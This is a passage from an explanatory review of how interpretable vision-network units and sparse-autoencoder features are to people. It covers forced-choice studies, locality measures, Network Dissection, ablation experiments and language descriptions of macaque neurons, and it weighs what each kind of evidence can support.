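| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.74 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.59 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

In a large heatmap, a feature that is equally active over a quarter of the pixels and inactive elsewhere scores about 0.5, and one that covers 1% scores about 0.9. The score doesn't depend on where the active pixels are, so a feature active in one small spot can score the same as one active in many scattered dots. The researchers also measured how well each heatmap compresses as an image file, since scattered dots take up more space. Networks with more compressible heatmaps tended to have higher scores, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

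They averaged *H* over the nine strongest photographs for each feature, then over all the features of a network. Across the six networks, this average had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. They suggest that a concentrated response gives people something definite to look at, such as an object part, while a diffuse response mixes that part with the surrounding scene. DINOv3 fits this explanation, since its training explicitly encourages local features and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

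### Agreement with human judgements of similarity

Colin and colleagues also tested whether networks that resemble people in other ways have features that people understand better. They found no clear advantage for networks that rely on the same parts of an image as people do, or for networks that agree with people about fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly look.

Agreement about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, did seem to matter. With THINGS, a collection of such human judgements, the rank correlation was 0.84 for localizability and 0.85 for both plausibility and agreement. With Levels, another set of broad judgements, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and were not significant.

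Colin and colleagues explain this by proposing that people more easily understand features that group things the way they do. This is plausible and fits the idea that a feature may be difficult because it follows the network's task instead of human categories. But the correlation of 0.84 would fall just short of significance at the 5% level in an exact test, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this property from locality with so few networks.

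A more general problem is that the two supervised networks took the top two places for localizability, plausibility and agreement, so any property on which they also take the top two places will correlate with all three. Even if the order within the top two and the order of the other networks were both random, the rank correlation would average 0.69.

In the published figures, plausibility has a rank correlation of −0.94 with how accurately each sparse autoencoder reconstructs its network's activations. People's descriptions therefore tended to fit best for the networks with the least accurate autoencoders, but nobody suggests that poor reconstruction makes features easier to understand. Colin and colleagues mention reconstruction only to rule out the possibility that the foundation models did badly because their autoencoders were worse.

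### Are the difficult features "superhuman"?

Colin and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation for the gap, that foundation models may perform so well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to a person.

The results don't directly test whether difficult features are the source of high performance. If they were, we would expect better networks to have more of them, which is compatible with the negative correlations with accuracy. But DINOv3 is one of the most capable networks in the study, and people understood its features about as well as CLIP's. A diffuse feature also needn't be superhuman, since it might respond to something as ordinary as a kitchen, which a click on one spot and a small crop would both capture badly.

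A better test would compare features within one network. The researchers already calculated how much each feature contributes to the network's answers. If the difficult features contributed more than the easy ones, or if removing them reduced accuracy more, the view that difficult features are superhuman would be more convincing.

### Why the two studies disagree about locality

A 2023 study found that concentrated activation didn't predict how easy a unit was to interpret, but in a 2026 study it was the best predictor of how easy a network's features were to interpret. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

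The 2023 study tested the network's original units, many of which probably mix several features. A unit that responds to both dogs' eyes and doorknobs may be active in only one small spot in each photograph and still be hard to understand. If sparse autoencoders separate such mixtures, the spatial concentration of activity might matter more for the directions they find than for the original units.

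The pictures also differed, because in 2023 people saw whole photographs without heatmaps and could easily overlook a feature confined to a small spot, as Borowski and colleagues suspected happened with eyes. In 2026 heatmaps showed them where to look. A concentrated response may make a feature harder to interpret when people have to find the spot themselves, but easier when it is already marked. The tasks differed in a similar way, since people can match two photographs without locating a feature but have to decide where it is to click on it.

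Then there is the difference between comparing units within a network and comparing networks. In this example, two networks have three features each.

| Network | Locality of its features | Scores of its features | Average locality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 85, 88, 85 | 0.7 | 86 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 70, 73, 70 | 0.4 | 71 |

Within each network, a feature's locality doesn't correlate with its score, but the network with more local features has the higher average score. Both findings could be correct if the networks differ in some other way that affects both locality and scores, such as how they were trained. Either way, a researcher couldn't use locality to pick out the easy features within a network.

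The 2026 study used the same kind of heatmap to measure locality and to score people's clicks. If RISE fails to find where a feature is active, the heatmap will be noisy and spread out, so the feature will have low locality and people will get low scores even if they click in the right place. Plausibility also depends on these heatmaps, which determine where the researchers crop the photographs. Agreement scoring doesn't use them, and agreement had the weakest correlation with locality, but the explanations shown to participants still included the heatmaps.

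The HSIC scores give some idea of how much this matters. The rank correlation between plausibility and localizability is 0.89 with RISE heatmaps and 0.60 with HSIC ones, though with six networks, part of the drop could be chance. Locality ranks the networks almost exactly as plausibility does, so its correlation with localizability would probably fall by a similar amount. The error in the chance level of the localizability score can't explain the original correlation between locality and localizability, because that error puts features with a small active region at a disadvantage.

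Researchers could settle much of this with existing data. Colin and colleagues tested almost 6,000 features, so they could check whether locality and localizability correlate within each network, measuring one with RISE and the other with HSIC. Researchers could also apply the Hoyer formula to the photographs that most strongly activate the units in IMI, where local contrast failed to predict difficulty. If locality predicted difficulty in both cases, the null result from 2023 would probably be due to the measure used. If it did so only for the autoencoder features, the mixing of features in single units or the missing heatmaps would be more likely explanations.

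## Whether network units correspond to human concepts

Researchers often call a unit a bed unit when the photographs that activate it most strongly show beds. The name can imply three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means for the bed unit | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | People can tell which photographs activate it most and least | A test with people, such as the forced choice |
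| Detection | It responds to beds and to little else | Its responses to a wide range of photographs, with and without beds |
| Use | The network relies on it as a sign that a bed is present | Changes to the unit that affect the network's answers where beds matter |

The claims get stronger from top to bottom. A network can use a unit as a sign of beds only if the unit detects beds. But a unit could detect beds even if people can't predict its responses, because how well they predict also depends on the pictures they see.

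### Object detectors in scene networks

Finding a unit for something outside the training labels is more surprising than finding a dog unit in a network trained on ImageNet, where many of the labels are dog breeds. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network on 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories of scene, such as bedroom and art gallery. The labels did not include the objects in each photograph.

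To find out which objects the network relied on, the researchers took photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They removed the objects one by one, each time choosing the one whose removal least changed the network's score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. A bed was among the objects left in 87% of bedrooms, and a bookcase was among those left in 96% of bookstores.

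Online workers then looked at the 60 images that activated each unit most, segmented to show the active region. They named what the images had in common and marked any that didn't fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, the name fitted more than three quarters of the images. In the deepest layer with feature maps, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. The researchers suggest that the other 115 may represent textures or parts, or that training was incomplete.

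The objects with the most units tended to be those that best distinguish scenes. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative for recognising a scene category, but only at 0.54 with how common the object was. This suggests that object units develop because they help with the task, though a correlation can't show that the network uses them. The workers also saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so the names they gave are better evidence for prediction than for detection.

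### Measuring the overlap with a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues developed a more direct test of detection in *Network Dissection* (2017). They combined several datasets into one, Broden, which labels 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

For each unit *k*, the researchers find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph *x* and mark the region *M*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) where the activation passes this level. They then compare it with *L*<sub>c</sub>(*x*), the region labelled with concept *c*:

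$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The *intersection over union* of two regions is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score is above 0.04.

Unlike the forced choice, the score falls both when the unit responds to other things and when it fails to respond to examples of the concept. A threshold of 0.04 is easier to reach for some concepts than for others. Suppose the dataset has 100,000 positions, so each unit is active at 500 of them.

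| Unit | Positions showing the concept | Active positions that show it | IoU | Counts as a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect lamp unit | 500 | 500 | 1 | Yes |
| Poor lamp unit | 500 | 40 | 0.042 | Yes |
| Sky unit | 20,000 | 500 | 0.025 | No |

The poor lamp unit counts as a detector even though 92% of its activity falls outside lamps. The sky unit is active only in the sky but doesn't count, because the 0.5% cut-off restricts it to a small part of the sky. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold of 0.04 doesn't change how networks rank, so the threshold is less of a problem for comparing networks than for deciding what a single unit detects.

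Even good examples of units that detect concepts overlap those concepts only partly. On the *Network Dissection* project page, the overlap scores for a selection of units that detect houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes range from 0.087 to 0.293. If a concept covers the same total area as a unit's active region, a score of 0.293 means that 45% of the active region shows the concept.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will also score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. This would probably happen with the high-low frequency detectors. The researchers also asked people whether labels described the image patches that activated each unit most strongly, testing only units that people had found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer,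 they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of those written by people. The method and people can also label the same unit differently. People called one unit a window detector, while the method labelled it "chequered".

### Rotating the units

A unit might match one of the 1,197 concepts by chance. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all 256. With the same concepts and threshold, the mixtures matched 80% fewer different concepts than the original units. Chance therefore explains at most a small part of the original matches.

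The rotation loses no information, because weighted sums of the mixtures recover the original activations exactly. Weighted sums also separated dogs from cars in the earlier example with two units. If the network's later layers reverse the rotation, its outputs stay the same.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also checked that a network can learn to work with the mixtures. They kept the lower layers of an AlexNet fixed and retrained the upper layers. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. They repeated the rotation ten times for networks trained on scenes and ten times for networks trained on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

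Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Bau and colleagues found that *batch normalisation*, a common technique that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of matched concepts, while accuracy was 50.5% with it and about 50.0% without it. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its units more easily as it learns. Training therefore does produce units that match concepts in some networks, but a network can do its task about equally well without them.

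### Are selective units important?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned whether the units that look most meaningful matter to the network. They measured a unit's *class selectivity*, which is high if it responds mainly to one of the network's categories:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

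Here μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation for the category that activates it most, and μ<sub>−max</sub> is its average for all other categories. They then *ablated* units one at a time, setting each one's activations to zero, and measured how much worse the network performed.

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than the others. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Selectivity also did not predict importance in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying single units, for example with activation maximisation, might be misleading.

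However, a unit can match a concept and still have low class selectivity. Suppose there are four categories of scene: ski resort, glacier, snowfield and beach. A unit that detects snow might have average activations of 8, 8, 8 and 0. Its average for the other three categories is 5.33, so its selectivity is (8 − 5.33)/(8 + 5.33) = 0.2, although "snow" describes it perfectly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity only for classes and that their results may not extend to features. But they got similar results with a measure that counts a unit's information about several categories, so low selectivity scores for units like the snow detector can't fully explain their results.

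### Damage to particular categories

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found another explanation by measuring the loss of accuracy in each category separately. When they removed a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Such losses barely change overall accuracy, because a drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally common categories lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

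Removing a single unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Because each category had only 200 test photographs, picking the worst of 365 categories will exaggerate the smaller drops somewhat, but luck can't plausibly explain a drop of 50 points. Removing the ten most important units for a category lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, whereas removing random units made hardly any difference.

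A unit's selectivity was a good predictor of the largest drop in accuracy for any one category, and its overlap with a concept was a weaker one. Higher values of both were associated with less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found for selectivity. The two studies are compatible because a specialised unit can be very important for a few categories but hardly affect average accuracy.

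*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extended this work to a larger network, VGG-16. The researchers ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to recognize a category in the training photographs. They then removed groups of units and tested the network on other photographs. Using separate photographs avoids the exaggeration that comes from selecting and measuring units on the same data. The table gives their results for ski resorts.

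| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing gives 50%) | Choosing among all 365 categories (guessing gives 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four most important units lowered the figure for ski resorts to 64.0%. Those units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, all plausible signs of a ski resort. Across the 365 categories, removing a category's 20 most important units left accuracy at 53.0% on average, while removing all the others instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. Units that were important for many categories also matched concepts better than units important for one or none, as we would expect if concepts such as snow help the network recognise several kinds of scene.

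### What removal shows about use

These experiments show that some units that match concepts are important, and that they affect sensible categories. This supports the use claim, but removing a unit removes its response to everything, not just to the matching concept. One VGG-16 unit can distinguish airliners and warplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy on a balanced test, yet its overlap with airplanes in scene photographs is only 9.0%. If removing it made the network worse at recognising runways, part of the damage might come from losing its response to something other than airplanes.

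A more specific test would compare photographs within a category. If the network uses a unit as a sign of snow, removing the unit should impair its recognition of ski resorts more in photographs with visible snow than in those without. Editing the snow out of a photograph should also affect the network's answer in much the same way as removing the unit.

Networks that generate images make it easier to see what a unit contributes. Bau and colleagues studied generators that had learned to produce realistic scenes without labels. In a generator for pictures of churches, switching off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. The parts of buildings that the trees had hidden appeared in the new images. Activating 20 door units added doors in reasonable places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. These units clearly affect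 whether the concept appears, but other parts of the network do too.

A removal that does no damage is hard to interpret. If 15 units detect buildings, removing one may change little because the other 14 remain. The results also vary between units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units were important for most categories, some for particular ones and some for none. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, agreed with Morcos and colleagues that interpretable units are not critical to a network's ability to handle new data. But they too used "interpretable" to mean selective for a class.

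### Units or directions

If a layer stores more features than it has units, concepts may correspond to directions in its activation space rather than to single units. Researchers can ask the same questions about directions as about units, and some already treat the two alike. For example, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts any part of a network that gives one number per input as a unit, including a direction from a sparse autoencoder.

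In the rotation experiment, single units matched far more concepts than the mixtures did, but the mixtures were random directions, which are a weak baseline. In a layer with 256 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.06 with any particular feature's direction. A unit with a cosine of 0.8 would match that feature much better than a random mixture, and a direction learned from the activations could match it better still. This is consistent with the 2024 experiments by Colin and colleagues, in which people did better with learned directions than with units.

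Units may also be special because many networks set negative activations to zero separately for each unit. The unit axes therefore affect the calculation in a way that other directions do not, which may make some features more likely to line up with units during training.

A close match to a concept is less informative for a direction chosen to fit that concept than for a unit, which is fixed before a researcher looks for the concept. A researcher who searches all the directions in a large layer for the one that best predicts "bed" may well find a good one, even if later layers ignore it. This would show that the layer contains information about beds, but not that the network uses that information. A sparse autoencoder reduces this problem because it finds its directions without concept labels, but those directions can depend on the random seed.

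Researchers have to test both whether people can understand these directions and whether the network uses them. Colin and colleagues came close in their 2026 study by asking people only about features that seemed important for classifying a photograph. They calculated importance by multiplying a feature's activation by how fast the category's score would change with that activation. For example, if the activation is 2 and each extra unit would raise the score by 0.5, the importance is 1.

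This estimates the feature's contribution, and it equals the effect of removing the feature only if the score changes at a constant rate. The score also came from a simple classifier that the researchers trained on top of each network. The features were useful to that classifier, but a model such as DINOv2 may not use them for the tasks it was trained on. A stronger test would use people's descriptions to predict which photographs removing a feature should affect, and then remove it.

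### Describing a monkey's neurons in words

Neuroscientists face a similar question about single neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to describe macaque neurons from V1, where the cortex first processes images, and V4, a later stage of visual processing.

The researchers used *digital twins*, networks trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and selected the 15 with the strongest predicted responses. If the neuron had enough baseline activity to be suppressed, they also selected the 15 with the weakest. A language model wrote detailed captions for these photographs and condensed the captions into a description of what excites or suppresses the neuron. An image generator made new pictures from the description. The researchers adjusted the position, size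 and rotation of each picture to get the most extreme response from the twin, and did the same with random photographs as a baseline.

| Area and description | Response the images had to reach | Neurons that reached it, generated images | Neurons that reached it, random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what excites the neuron | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, what suppresses it | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
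| V1, what excites the neuron | Above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, what suppresses it | Below the 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The percentiles refer to the predicted responses to ImageNet photographs. A neuron counted as a success if its best generated picture reached the target. The baseline may have been stricter and not counted the best of several photographs, because its figures are low, while ten random photographs, even without any adjustment, would have a 40% chance of including one above the 95th percentile. If so, the comparison exaggerates the advantage of the descriptions.

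The researchers never showed the pictures to the monkeys. They also excluded neurons that the twins predicted poorly, which left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4. The successful descriptions of what excites V4 neurons therefore cover only about half of those recorded. Lad and colleagues warn that the language model, the image generator and the V4 twin all learned from images that overlap heavily with ImageNet, which could make the results look better than they are.

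The study also provides evidence about artificial networks, because each V4 twin is a weighted combination of activations in a ResNet-50. It is in effect a direction in a vision network, chosen to imitate a neuron. The results suggest that people could describe many such directions in words. The test is more demanding than the forced choice in one respect, because the new pictures had to come from the description alone.

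A description that produces strong responses may still be incomplete, because the neuron might respond equally strongly to something else. A description also need not match a concept people already have. The researchers asked for concrete visual details, such as a dark, glossy sphere with a bright highlight, rather than a name such as "eye". They did not silence any neurons to see whether the monkey's perception changed, so the study did not test whether perception depends on them.

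A unit in a vision network could be hard to describe in words but easy to describe with a formula, as some neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, may be. Neuroscientists describe many V1 neurons well with Gabor functions, mathematical patterns of stripes that fade towards the edges. The exact angle and spacing of the stripes matter, and everyday language rarely specifies them.

### What a forced-choice score can support

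High accuracy in the forced-choice task is good evidence for the prediction claim, at least for the extreme photographs that people saw. It is much weaker evidence for detection. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 photographs contain a bed, including all of the 200 that most activate a unit. People could score 100% when the queries come from the two ends of the activation ranking. But those 200 are only a fifth of the photographs with beds, so the unit might miss the other 800 and respond to tablecloths instead.

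Some of the random mixtures in the rotation experiment had this weakness. Zhou and colleagues describe one whose strongest image patches consistently showed heads, although it overlapped with heads across the whole dataset less than the best single unit did. People might well find the mixture and the unit equally easy in a forced-choice task.

The task can't provide direct evidence that the network uses its units, because nobody changes the network. Even the untrained ResNet-50, which hadn't yet learned to use its units for anything, scored above chance on the automated version.

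A low score is also weak evidence that a unit does not detect a familiar concept. People may fail because the pictures are misleading, as probably happened with the photographs for the 5b map, or because they overlook the relevant part. Still, if a unit detects beds, people should usually be able to see beds in the photographs that activate it most strongly, so a low score should make us somewhat less confident that it does. Suppose people fail on 10% of units that detect a familiar concept and on 40% of other units. A failure would then reduce the odds that a unit detects a familiar concept to a quarter of what they were.

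A low score is even weaker evidence of whether the unit matters to the network. Removing a unit shows how important it is, whether or not people understand it. A unit that responds to both beds and something unrelated could be hard for people to interpret and still help the network recognise bedrooms, if later layers combine it with units that tell the two apart. The network would then use the concept of a bed without any single unit representing it.
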